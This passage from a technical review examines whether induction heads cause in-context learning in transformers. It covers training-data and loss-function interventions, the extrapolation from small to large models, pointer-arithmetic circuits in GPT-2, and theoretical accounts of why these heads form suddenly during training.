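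Ignoring these texts delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts made little difference. Adding texts with matching repeated phrases, chosen without the influence scores, also had a weaker effect, so the method seems to find something more specific than repetition alone.

The in-context learning score changed with the induction heads in both directions. Chen and colleagues describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, but grant that a hidden common factor could still be responsible. They compare the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50, so their values aren't directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.4 nats.

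That qualification matters more than they suggest. They select the texts for their effect on one head, but ignoring a text removes its effect on every weight in the model. Repetitive texts could also strengthen other components that predict repeated material, and these would change the score at the same time. The experiment shows that certain texts affect both the heads and the score, but not that they affect the score *through* the heads, although that is the most natural reading.

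The chosen texts are also not strictly necessary, as the paper suggests at one point. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. In another test, the researchers randomly masked 95% of the texts in the window so that the model learned nothing from those texts, and the induction scores still rose noticeably.

This makes sense if nearly all text pushes the model towards induction. Influential texts turned up at an even rate throughout the period, and those from early, middle and late stretches worked about equally well. Overall, the texts that helped the head outweighed those that hindered it. Each training step for the 14-million-parameter model uses 1,024 texts, so masking 95% still leaves about 50. A random sample of 50 gives a noisier estimate of the best direction to move the weights, but the direction is the same on average. Chen and colleagues describe the process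 as steady accumulation, with the most repetitive texts supplying more of the signal per text. Their interventions can therefore test whether the score follows the timing of the heads, but can't stop the heads from forming. More precise control may be possible. Şahin and colleagues describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who could speed up, delay or prevent induction in a three-million-parameter model by giving individual tokens more or less weight during training.

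Chen and colleagues also looked at what happened to the other heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads mostly moved in the same direction, and none changed its induction score by more than about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others became stronger, which may have compensated for the loss. These observations are preliminary, but such compensation would make single heads a poor guide to the mechanism in larger models, because weakening one head could have little effect on in-context learning if others made up for it.

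### Taking away the reward for copying

Changing the training objective can go further than deleting texts, because it can keep the incentive to copy low throughout training. Şahin and colleagues did this with a method called Hapax, named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. The model trains on the same texts, but the loss leaves out any token that completes a pair seen earlier in the same context. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the prediction of the second "Dursley" doesn't count towards the loss.

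In practice, this removes the reward for copying after a repeated token and also penalises copying when it is wrong. If the second "Mrs" precedes "Potter", that token counts towards the loss, and a model that predicted "Dursley" is penalised. The trained heads show signs of this pressure. Among the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token an induction head would copy, compared with two in the normally trained model.

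The main comparison used two models with a billion parameters each, both trained on 41.7 billion tokens. On repeated random tokens, the Hapax model's final accuracy was 66% below the normal model's. To test whether Hapax did worse only because it had less training signal, the researchers trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, that model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for Hapax.

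Induction heads also no longer formed suddenly. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, but only one did in the Hapax model, and it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. The ordinary in-context learning score didn't jump, and it seemed to get worse during training. Like the experiments on smaller models, this result closely links the jump in the score to copying.

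The results for few-shot learning were different. Şahin and colleagues used 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model can't normally find the answer by copying from the prompt. For example, the prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ask for the capital of Egypt. Each prompt gave five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. To rule this out, they ran every task again with examples that never contained the correct answer.

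| Type of task | Normal model | Hapax | Normal model, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

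Overall, the Hapax model did about as well as the normal one, and better when the examples excluded the answer. It also acquired these abilities at about the same point in training. On the sentence-level tasks, the normal model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the prompt no longer contained the answer, so much of what looked like learning from examples was probably copying.

The Hapax model was worse at tasks that need copying, namely repeating random tokens and nearly all the tasks where the answer has to come from the prompt. It was also much worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps its loss was 3.76 nats, against 2.67 for the normal model, which means it typically gave the correct token only about a third as much probability. Some of that gap comes from the penalty on copying, so the gap overstates what a model would lose if it had merely never learned to copy.

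This division fits other evidence that different heads handle copying and meaning. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, removing the heads that copy individual tokens makes a model paraphrase text it would otherwise repeat word for word, while separate "concept" heads handle word-level translation. Şahin and colleagues found that concept heads and function-vector heads still develop under Hapax, and that function-vector heads remain important for the abstractive tasks.

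Hapax didn't eliminate induction, though. One strong prefix-matching head, several weaker ones and some ability to copy remained. Previous-token heads may be partly responsible, because they also help with other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word. When the researchers inserted the output of a partly trained layer containing such heads into an untrained network, the highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, with no further training. A few heads may therefore be biased towards prefix matching from the start.

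A stricter version also ignored tokens that completed a similar earlier pair, such as one that differs only by a leading space. It excluded 52.5% of all tokens and reduced random copying by 89%. The resulting model did worse than the normal model on most of the tasks where they differed significantly, but it did better on 16 of 26 tasks when the examples excluded the answer. Its lower scores are hard to attribute to weaker induction because it also lost a lot of training signal unrelated to exact copying.

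The absolute scores are low. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends, but still larger models might use induction for harder tasks that these models can't do. But if a sudden burst of induction heads had to come before abstractive few-shot learning, the Hapax model should have failed or at least fallen behind.

### Needed, trigger, or most of the work?

The claim that induction heads "cause" in-context learning can mean that a trained model needs them, that their formation triggers the sudden improvement, or that they produce most of the model's in-context learning. One of these can be true without the others. The formation of induction heads could trigger the improvement even if the trained model no longer needs them, and the model could need them even if other mechanisms produce most of its in-context learning.

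Ablation directly tests whether a trained model needs its induction heads. The evidence that the in-context learning score depends on them is strong in small attention-only models and reasonable in small models with MLPs. However, the other components of these models adapted to the induction heads during training. A model trained without induction heads might have reached the same score another way, as the models with a dedicated copying head suggest.

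Only an intervention during training can show that the formation of induction heads triggers the jump in in-context learning. Some interventions now provide better evidence than the 2022 correlations alone. The in-context learning score improves earlier when induction is made easier, its improvement shifts when changes to the training data shift the formation of the heads, and it doesn't jump when copying no longer helps prediction. But all these interventions also change something besides the heads. Experiments that clamp one part of the circuit while the rest trains are more precise, but they use small models and synthetic tasks.

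In an attention-only model, it is clear what it means for induction heads to account for most of in-context learning, because the heads' contributions add up. It is much less clear in a model with MLPs and redundant heads, because the effects of removing heads one at a time don't sum to the effect of removing them together. The answer also depends on the ability. Induction heads could account for most of the in-context learning score and still contribute little to tasks like naming the capital of Egypt. At a billion parameters, a model with one strong prefix-matching head did about as well on such tasks as a model with twelve. Removing that one head and running the 34 tasks again would show whether even one is needed.

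## How does the argument move from small models to large ones?

Anthropic's own interventions stopped at six layers, but its hypothesis is about models with dozens of layers and billions of parameters. Olsson and colleagues propose that large models contain circuits that work like the two-layer circuit, or much like it, and that these circuits do most of the in-context learning. They couldn't read such circuits from the weights of large models and didn't ablate heads in them, so they extrapolate:

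1. In small attention-only models, induction heads produce most of the in-context learning score. Researchers can follow the mechanism through the weights, and removing the heads removes most of the score.
2. Models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters go through the same phase change. The score jumps by about the same amount, and induction heads form in the same stretch of training.
3. If another mechanism took over as models grew, the measurements should look different from some size onwards, and they don't.
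4. The simplest explanation is therefore that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in large models too.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is valid only if a different mechanism would have changed the measurements. Olsson and colleagues call the extrapolation a matter of judgment and point out that large models often behave very differently from small ones.

### How the researchers grade their evidence

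Olsson and colleagues separately grade the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it. For each class of model, they give each claim the grade of its strongest supporting argument.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
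| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating for the larger claim in large models is based on the timing of the phase change. The extrapolation from small models is labeled only "analogy", and the table's ablation row has no entry for large models.

The smaller claim, that induction heads produce some of the improvement in prediction later in a text, is much easier to defend. An induction head searches the preceding text for the nearest match to the current context and copies what followed it. This works better when there is more text to search, so the head should help more at the 500th token than at the 50th. This reasoning applies to any model that has induction heads, but it doesn't tell us what share of the improvement they produce.

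The table also shows that, even among small models, the evidence for the larger claim is weaker for those with MLPs, because removing heads one at a time is then harder to interpret. Large language models have MLPs, so the extrapolation should start from the middle column, where the causal evidence is only medium.

### Six models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

The evidence for step 2 comes from the six larger models, which Olsson and colleagues call "full-scale". The last column of the table below, calculated from each model's layer and head counts, gives the number of pairs of heads in different layers. In each pair, the head in the later layer could use the other's output.

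| Parameters (without embeddings) | Layers | Attention heads | Pairs of heads in different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 4 | 32 | 384 |
| 42 million | 6 | 72 | 2,160 |
| 200 million | 10 | 200 | 18,000 |
| 810 million | 16 | 512 | 122,880 |
| 2.7 billion | 24 | 1,152 | 635,904 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 | 1,248,000 |

The two smallest models in the series are about as deep as the small models in the other experiments, so the progression from small to large is fairly continuous. Some details differ. The full-scale models were trained on an improved version of the small models' data, and they include "local" heads, which can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens.

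Olsson and colleagues compared how fast the models learn by plotting how much the loss falls for each proportional increase in training data. The order of the curves from small models to large ones reverses at the phase change, which is another sign that the phase change is the same event at every size.

One-layer models are the exception here too. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that one-layer transformers don't follow the scaling laws that describe how loss falls as deeper models grow. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be because one-layer models lack induction heads. On this view, the important change comes between one layer and two, with no comparable change between two layers and forty.

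But the measurements on the full-scale models are coarse. Each model has only 14 or 15 checkpoints, and the published graphs of prefix-matching scores show a sample of 100 heads per model, biased towards high-scoring heads. For the largest model, the graphs leave out 1,500 heads.

The similar paths on the maps of predictions are also weaker evidence than they look. The researchers computed separate maps for the small and full-scale models, so the axes differ. Two paths can turn at the same stage of training while the underlying predictions change in different ways. Olsson and colleagues do report that the changes on the *Harry Potter* paragraph look alike across models, which somewhat reduces this concern.

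### Three heads in the largest model

Even if large models have induction heads, copying names and phrases seems too simple to account for most of what they learn from context. Olsson and colleagues therefore looked in their 13-billion-parameter model for heads that pass the test on random tokens and also do something more abstract. They present three heads:

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
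|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal-copying head does what the two-layer account predicts. In text from *Harry Potter*, it helps the model repeat "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son", and it also helps repeat the opening sentences when they appear a second time.

For the translation head, the researchers used a prompt with the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model reads the German, the head attends to the word in the earlier sentences whose meaning should come next. After "größte" ("largest"), for instance, that word in the English sentence is "temple". The attended position jumps where the languages order their words differently.

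However, the head doesn't always raise the probability of the right translation directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first. This is plausible for a head in layer 7, which has 33 layers after it, and the low copying score also suggests that the head doesn't simply raise the probability of the token it attends to.

The pattern-matching head works on an artificial task. Each line contains two words and a number: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. A line might read "April frog: 0" or "blue pear: 3". At the colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25% if it spread its attention evenly over all earlier lines. It often gives little attention to lines that share a word but have a different type. At "January bird",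 for example, it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". Only the matching is abstract, because the answer is a digit that the head can copy directly.

Olsson and colleagues place the pattern-matching head in layer 8 in their table but in layer 26 in their text. This is probably a slip, but it matters because they argue that the same head does both literal copying and pattern matching, and the discrepancy leaves it unclear whether the scores belong to the head in the demonstration.

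They call the examples anecdotal and grade them as "plausibility". They say they have found many induction heads that can translate, but don't estimate how many of the model's 1,600 heads do anything similar. They also didn't remove the three heads to see whether the model got worse at the tasks.

### Matching on meaning

The proposal is that a circuit for copying exact tokens could come to translate through "fuzzy" matching. When the current token is A, the head would find something similar to A, followed by something similar to B, and predict B.

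The circuit itself would need little change, because attention scores already measure similarity. In the toy model of "Mr Dursley left Mr", an exact match scored 5 and got 98% of the attention. If the slots held meanings instead, and a word and its translation were similar enough to score 4, the matching position would still get about 95%. This requires earlier layers to give similar representations to words with similar meanings, which deep models have plenty of room to do.

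Olsson and colleagues suggest two ways this could relate to literal copying. Perhaps the head has learned a general procedure, and copying is a special case of it, just as repeating an English sentence is a special case of translating it. Or perhaps the head copies literally when it reads the token embeddings directly, and works more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed. They couldn't test either idea in a model with MLPs.

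Some later findings fit the idea that induction heads in larger models use richer matches than the two-layer account describes. Saanum tested heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B on sequences in which a token's successor depends on the context. One head attended equally to the possible successors for the first three repetitions, then attended more to the one from the matching context. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports separate concept heads, which fits less well with the idea that the same heads do both jobs.

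The post *some common confusion about induction heads*, by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, offers the reverse explanation. Some heads may process ordinary text in complicated ways, using grammar, meaning and whatever else is available. Random tokens have none of this structure, so repetition is almost the only thing that helps prediction. The heads would then fall back on induction, and the test would classify them as induction heads.

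Researchers have studied, for example, how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Four heads in the circuit for this task rank in the top 10% on both copying and prefix matching, but only two of them are induction heads. The other two are "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. The induction heads' output reaches the name movers through a further set of heads.

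This exposes a gap between steps 1 and 2. "Induction head" refers to a mechanism that researchers have traced in small models, but to a score on random tokens in large ones. Even in small models, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* found that the simple version of the mechanism is incomplete. The extrapolation works only if the score indicates the mechanism and the head also uses that mechanism on ordinary text.

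### What looks different in deeper models

Olsson and colleagues report that the location of induction heads changes with model size. In the small attention-only models, the heads form in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more often in the second-to-last layer. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most are in the first half of the network.

A head in the last layer of an attention-only model can only influence the prediction directly, so its function is easy to describe. But a head in the first half of a 40-layer model has at least 20 layers after it that can use its output for something else, as in the "Mary" circuit.

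The 24- and 40-layer models also contain a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. They attend to the token that followed last time and make it less likely. These "anti-copying" heads aren't induction heads by the 2022 definition, and Olsson and colleagues list them among their unexplained findings. They look the same as induction heads on a graph of prefix-matching scores, so some of the rising curves for the two largest models may belong to anti-copying heads.

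Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, studied how induction builds up across the layers of three fully trained models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL. He gave each model a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same sequence again, shrank the embedding of one token by about 5%, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position.

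In the early layers of Gemma, the strongest response comes 64 positions later, at the second copy of the same token. By the end of the model, it comes 63 positions later, just before the second copy, where the model has to predict the token. This shift is a sign of induction, and it happens mainly between layers 15 and 20 of 26.

The shift happens differently in the other two models. In GPT-2-XL, it is smooth and stretches over roughly layers 15 to 30 of 48. In Llama, the peak moves back and forth several times in the early layers before it settles. None of the three models closely resembles the two-layer account, which has a single step where one head reads what another has written.

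In Gemma, the MLP layers contribute about as much to the response as the attention layers. An MLP that merely amplifies a signal from an attention head would also increase the response, so this doesn't show that MLPs do half of the induction. Luick also used only random tokens. Still, his results make it hard to assume that the circuit in a large model is the two-head circuit with a few additions.

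### Pointer arithmetic

The clearest case of a different circuit producing the same behaviour is in GPT-2, where the circuit uses stored positions. Olsson and colleagues call this "pointer arithmetic". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of this circuit next to those of the usual one.

On "Mr Dursley left Mr", the steps are:

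1. At the second "Mr", in position 4, a "duplicate-token" head attends to the first "Mr", in position 1. It copies the *position* of that token into the residual stream at position 4.
2. The induction head forms its query from the copied position and shifts it forward by one, from 1 to 2.
3. It attends to the token in position 2, which is "Dursley", and copies it.

Suppose the model stores position *p* as the pair cos(*ωp*), sin(*ωp*). Rotating the pair by the angle *ω* gives cos(*ω*(*p* + 1)), sin(*ω*(*p* + 1)), which is position *p* + 1. The rotation is the same for every *p*, so one fixed matrix moves every position forward by one.

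This form of Q-composition works without a previous-token head, but only if the residual stream contains position information. Anthropic's models don't add any to it, so their heads have no stored position to copy.

GPT-2 probably uses both routes. The post *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, as step 1 requires. But *Talking Heads* (2024) treats another pair of heads in GPT-2 as an ordinary K-composition circuit, with a previous-token head feeding an induction head in the next layer. According to the illustrated guide *Induction heads*, the Q-composition version seems to form less easily, although this depends a lot on the architecture. Recent overviews such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still present K-composition as the typical mechanism.

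Pointer arithmetic is still induction, so it is consistent with the claim that induction drives in-context learning. But it shows that two models can get the same prefix-matching score from different circuits. Telling the circuits apart requires intervening on the models. Removing the previous-token heads should disrupt a K-composition head's attention and leave a pointer head's attention largely intact, while removing the duplicate-token heads should do the reverse.

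### Why do models of every size score about 0.4?

After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have nearly the same in-context learning score, about 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues treat this as evidence of continuity between small and large models. It is also one of the strangest results in their paper, because larger models are better at almost everything else and might be expected to gain more from context.

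Models of different sizes still showed similar differences in loss when the researchers compared the last token of an 8,192-token text with many earlier positions, so the choice of positions doesn't explain the similarity. Around the 100th token, the small models even improve slightly faster than the large ones.

Large models predict better than small models at every position, but most of the gap opens within the first ten tokens. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a large model's loss is 0.1 nats lower than a small model's on the first token, 0.7 lower on the tenth, and 0.8 lower on both the 50th and the 500th. From the first token to the 500th, the large model's loss falls by 0.7 nats more than the small model's. But their in-context learning scores are identical, because the score measures only the improvement after the 50th token.

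Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models can extract more from a short opening because they have learned more about the world. A large model may recognise a type of document from a few words, where a small model needs a paragraph. The remaining 0.4 nats are then probably harder to gain, just as they are late in training. Olsson and colleagues say this makes the result "strange" rather than "shocking".

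This weakens step 3 considerably. The score leaves out the stretch of text where large and small models differ most, so it could miss a mechanism that helps large models there. It also doesn't track abilities that depend on model size. Brown and colleagues found that performance on tasks such as arithmetic can change abruptly as models grow, while the score stays the same. Olsson and colleagues ask why their measurements show no sign of a change, and part of the answer may be that this measurement isn't sensitive to it.

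### Could other heads do more of the work?

For large models, Olsson and colleagues find a version of the shared-cause explanation the most compelling alternative. Other "composition heads", which also use an earlier head's output to determine where to attend, may form along with the induction heads, and large models can contain many more of them. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads that could work together, while the 13-billion-parameter model has about 1.25 million. Above some size, the other composition heads could together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads.

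One candidate is the group of heads that connect induction heads to name movers in GPT-2. Function-vector heads may be another, since *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that they are mostly distinct from induction heads and sit slightly deeper in the model. There may also be types that nobody has described. A comment on *some common confusion about induction heads* describes an experiment that replaced the distant context individual heads in GPT-2 Small receive with unrelated text. For some heads with low induction scores, this made the model noticeably worse at using context. It was unclear what those heads do or when in training they form.

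The training curves can't distinguish this alternative from the 2022 account, since both predict the same changes at the same time. The three example heads can't either, because both accounts allow some induction heads to do abstract work.

The constant score is weak evidence against the alternative. If large models added many useful mechanisms to the induction heads they share with small ones, we might expect the score to rise with size. But the extra mechanisms might only make up for the increasing difficulty of the remaining predictions.

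A better test is to check which predictions improve during the jump. Composition heads that do something other than induction should help with tokens the model can't predict by copying. When Şahin and colleagues left out the tokens that copying would predict, the jump in their one-billion-parameter model disappeared. At that size, the sudden improvement seems to come almost entirely from better prediction of repeated text, so other heads can't have contributed much unless they also help with repetition.

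The same result suggests that induction heads don't do fuzzy matching, or matching on meaning, as soon as they form. If they did, tokens without an exact earlier match should also have become suddenly easier to predict. Perhaps fuzzy matching develops later and more gradually, as earlier layers learn better representations. In that case, the phase change marks when literal copying begins but is little evidence about the abilities that would make induction heads important in large models. The result also comes from a model less than a tenth the size of Anthropic's largest, so the pattern could be different in larger models.

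Training large models with smeared keys would test the two explanations more directly. If induction causes most of the jump at every size, nearly all of the jump should come earlier than usual in large models too. If other composition heads matter more as models grow, a smaller share of the jump should come early in larger models.

One could also remove all the induction heads at once from models of several sizes. If the 2022 account is right, the score should fall at every size to roughly its level before the phase change, below 0.15 nats. If the alternative is right, larger models should keep more of their score.

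Other circuits use the output of induction heads, so removing the heads completely would damage those circuits too and make induction look more important than it is. Cutting only the direct path from the heads to the logits would make induction look less important than it is, because it would miss cases like the translation head, whose output seems to need further processing. If the remaining heads didn't compensate for the loss, the true share would probably lie between the two results.

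## Why do induction heads form suddenly?

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, yet induction heads form in one short stretch. The usual explanation is that an induction circuit has several parts, and each is nearly useless without the others. Finding the right earlier token doesn't lower the loss if nothing copies that token to the output, and copying doesn't help if the head attends to the wrong token. While every part is weak, training strengthens each one only slowly. Once they all work a little, improving one part means that improving the others lowers the loss more, so the rest of the circuit forms quickly.

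Experiments on small transformers support this explanation, and several groups have derived how long the wait should be. But this work uses artificial tasks and simplified networks, and some of the results don't match those from language models.

### Multiplying three factors

Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* measure how well a model has learned three parts of a circuit, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If the circuit works only as well as the product of the three, a simple loss is

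L = ½(1 − *abc*)²

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use a version with vectors in place of single numbers, which they extended from earlier work by Jermyn and Shlegeris. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, each number changes at a rate equal to the downhill slope of the loss. For *a*, this gives

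d*a*/d*t* = (1 − *abc*) · *bc*

How fast *a* grows therefore depends on *b* and *c*. If both are 0.1, *a* grows roughly a hundredth as fast as it would if both were 1.

The table below illustrates this with made-up numbers. Every factor starts at 0.1 unless we clamp it, meaning we hold it at 1 from the beginning.

| Factors left to learn | Product at the start | Time to reach 0.1 | Time to reach 0.5 | Time to reach 0.9 |
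|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.001 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Two, with the third clamped | 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| One, with the other two clamped | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

If we say the plateau ends when the product reaches one half, it lasts about 9 time units with three factors and about 2.3 with two. With three factors, the loss barely changes for 8 units, and then most of the improvement comes in the next 2. With a single factor, there is no plateau. The loss decays exponentially, falling fastest at the start.

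With three factors, the wait depends strongly on the starting values. If the factors start at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the wait grows from about 9 units to about 19 with three factors, but only from 2.3 to 3.0 with two. If all three start at exactly zero, they never change, because every slope is zero there. Singh and colleagues prove that this point is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving each factor a small distance *ε* in the right direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to *ε*³ with three factors and *ε*² with two. A circuit with more parts therefore starts in a flatter region and stays on the plateau longer.

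None of the three factors jumps by itself. Each one moves continuously, and the sudden drop in the loss comes from multiplying them.

### Supplying parts of the circuit ready-made

To test whether an induction circuit behaves like this product, Singh and colleagues did the equivalent of setting *c* to 1 in a real network. From the first training step, they replaced some of the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) with the values a perfect component would produce, and let the rest of the network learn.

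Their networks are attention-only transformers with two layers of eight heads each. Each input has the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for labels. The network has to give the label paired with the first "A", which is 0. Any character can appear with any label, so the network has to look the answer up in the sequence. A training run took about seven minutes on a laptop.

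The networks soon learn to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives an accuracy of 50% and a loss of 0.69 nats. They stay there for a while, then their accuracy rises to 99.99% as induction heads form in the second layer. The finished networks also handle characters and pairs of labels that they never saw in training.

The researchers then clamped different parts of the circuit, using a single second-layer head:

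| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Nearly the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
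| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits cause the delay. The first attends to the previous token and carries its identity forward. The second matches the current token against that information, and the third copies the label to the output. The third subcircuit's role was unexpected because most earlier explanations focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy to learn. No clamping experiment leaves the previous-token head as the only part to be learned, so the evidence that it would develop smoothly by itself is indirect.

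The subcircuits also respond to different features of the data. Increasing the number of characters made only matching slower to learn, while increasing the number of labels made only copying much slower. Both changes delay the phase change in the full network, so their effects would look alike without the clamps. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, though they didn't test this on text.

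Clamping also shows why measurements from checkpoints can mislead. The researchers took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one perfect matching, and measured how well it copied. Copying still seemed to appear suddenly. In an ordinary run, the model can't learn to copy until the other parts provide a useful signal, so copying improves late even when it is measured alone. A sudden improvement in one component therefore doesn't show that the component is hard to learn.

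The clamps make the remaining task a little easier because they supply the first layer's output in a form that keeps the current token and the previous token separate. The researchers couldn't insert a trained first layer from another network, because networks with different random starting weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. The networks also have no MLP layers, and their loss counts only the final answer, whereas a language model gets a training signal at every token, much of it unrelated to induction.

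### More heads than the task needs

In these networks, all eight second-layer heads come to behave at least somewhat like induction heads. The strongest reaches about 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, and those seven together do about as well without it. Removing any one of the weaker heads has almost no effect. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against judging a head by removing only that head.

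When the researchers kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, the network still learned the task, whichever head they chose, but the phase change usually came later. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning even though the finished network doesn't need them. This fits the explanation based on interacting parts, since more heads give the network more chances to start with a combination that already works slightly.

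It is less clear why the weaker heads keep developing after the strongest one has nearly solved the task. They might specialise in its mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. The strongest head alone gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads also tend to do worse than usual on these, so the sequences seem to be hard for every head. However, some later heads are better at copying particular labels that the strongest head copies badly. Singh and colleagues leave the question open.

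Even in a network built for this one task, the circuit is also more complicated than one previous-token head feeding one induction head. Three first-layer heads attend to the previous token, and each can support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The other five first-layer heads help with copying, and removing them while keeping the second layer's attention fixed cuts accuracy to 34%.

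### Counting tokens before counting pairs

A plateau can also last longer because the model has found a simpler strategy that works fairly well. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) studies this with Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every training sequence uses a new random table of probabilities, so the model has to estimate the table from the sequence itself.

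Take a made-up sequence with two symbols, "A B A B A A B A", and predict what comes next. A model that ignores the sequence gives each symbol 50%. A model that counts single tokens (unigrams) sees five As and three Bs, and gives A about 63%. A model that counts pairs (bigrams) looks only at what followed each earlier A, which was B three times and A once. The best estimate for a pair, if every probability table was equally likely beforehand, is

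(times the pair occurred + 1) / (times its first token was followed by anything + number of symbols)

This gives B a probability of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 67%. The two ways of counting lead to opposite predictions, and counting pairs is the correct method for a Markov chain.

Edelman and colleagues trained small attention-only transformers, mostly on sequences built from two or three symbols. The models first predict all symbols equally, then count single tokens, then switch rapidly to counting pairs. By the end of training, the first layer attends to the previous token, and the second attends to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The researchers call this a statistical induction head because it averages over all the earlier matches to get a probability; with a single match, it would simply copy the token that followed.

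Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that counting single tokens delays the better solution. They trained one transformer on chains in which every symbol is equally common in the long run, so counting single tokens helps little. They trained another on a mixture in which a quarter of the sequences could be predicted only from single-token counts. When they tested both on the original kind of chain, the first had learned much faster. The mixture also had fewer sequences from which to learn about pairs, which could explain part of the gap.

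This explanation adds to the one based on the product of three factors, in which a model on the plateau has found nothing useful. Here the model has found a partial solution, and training continues to reinforce it.

The researchers also reduced the transformer to a minimal model with one set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and another for what the second layer matches. The learning signal for the first layer depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights, so the second layer has to learn first. The analysis also predicts that before the first layer settles on looking one token back, it favors looking back any odd number of tokens, although only the previous token is clearly useful. The full transformers show the same pattern, which suggests that the minimal model captures something about how they learn.

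This task is closer to text than the character-and-label task, because the next token is uncertain and the loss counts every position. But language has tens of thousands of tokens instead of two or three, and many of its patterns carry over from one text to the next. A language model can therefore learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" without looking at the earlier context, while this task has no such patterns to learn. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data and don't check how well the model copes with a different distribution of chains. The first point is fair, but the second seems too strong, since Edelman and colleagues trained on one distribution and tested on another. The task doesn't require MLP layers, so leaving them out matters less here than it would for text.

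### Nineteen dimensions, three of which matter

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study how much of the space of possible weights a network explores during training. Their network is given *N* pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label. Each layer's output goes into separate slots beside the earlier information, rather than being added to the residual stream as in an ordinary transformer. They also leave out the MLPs and the matrices that transform what a head copies.

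This network has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the size of an item's vector, or about 115,000 if *D* is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that if all the weights start at zero, they stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, however large *D* is. The proof uses symmetry: rotating all the item vectors together gives equally likely data, so training treats every direction alike. Half of the blocks of weights therefore stay at zero, and the rest remain multiples of a few fixed matrices. There are 19 such multipliers, with 3 in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

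Only three of them become large, and together they form an induction head:

- *α* makes each label attend to the item before it.
- *β* makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
- *γ* sends the label that the second layer has retrieved to the output.

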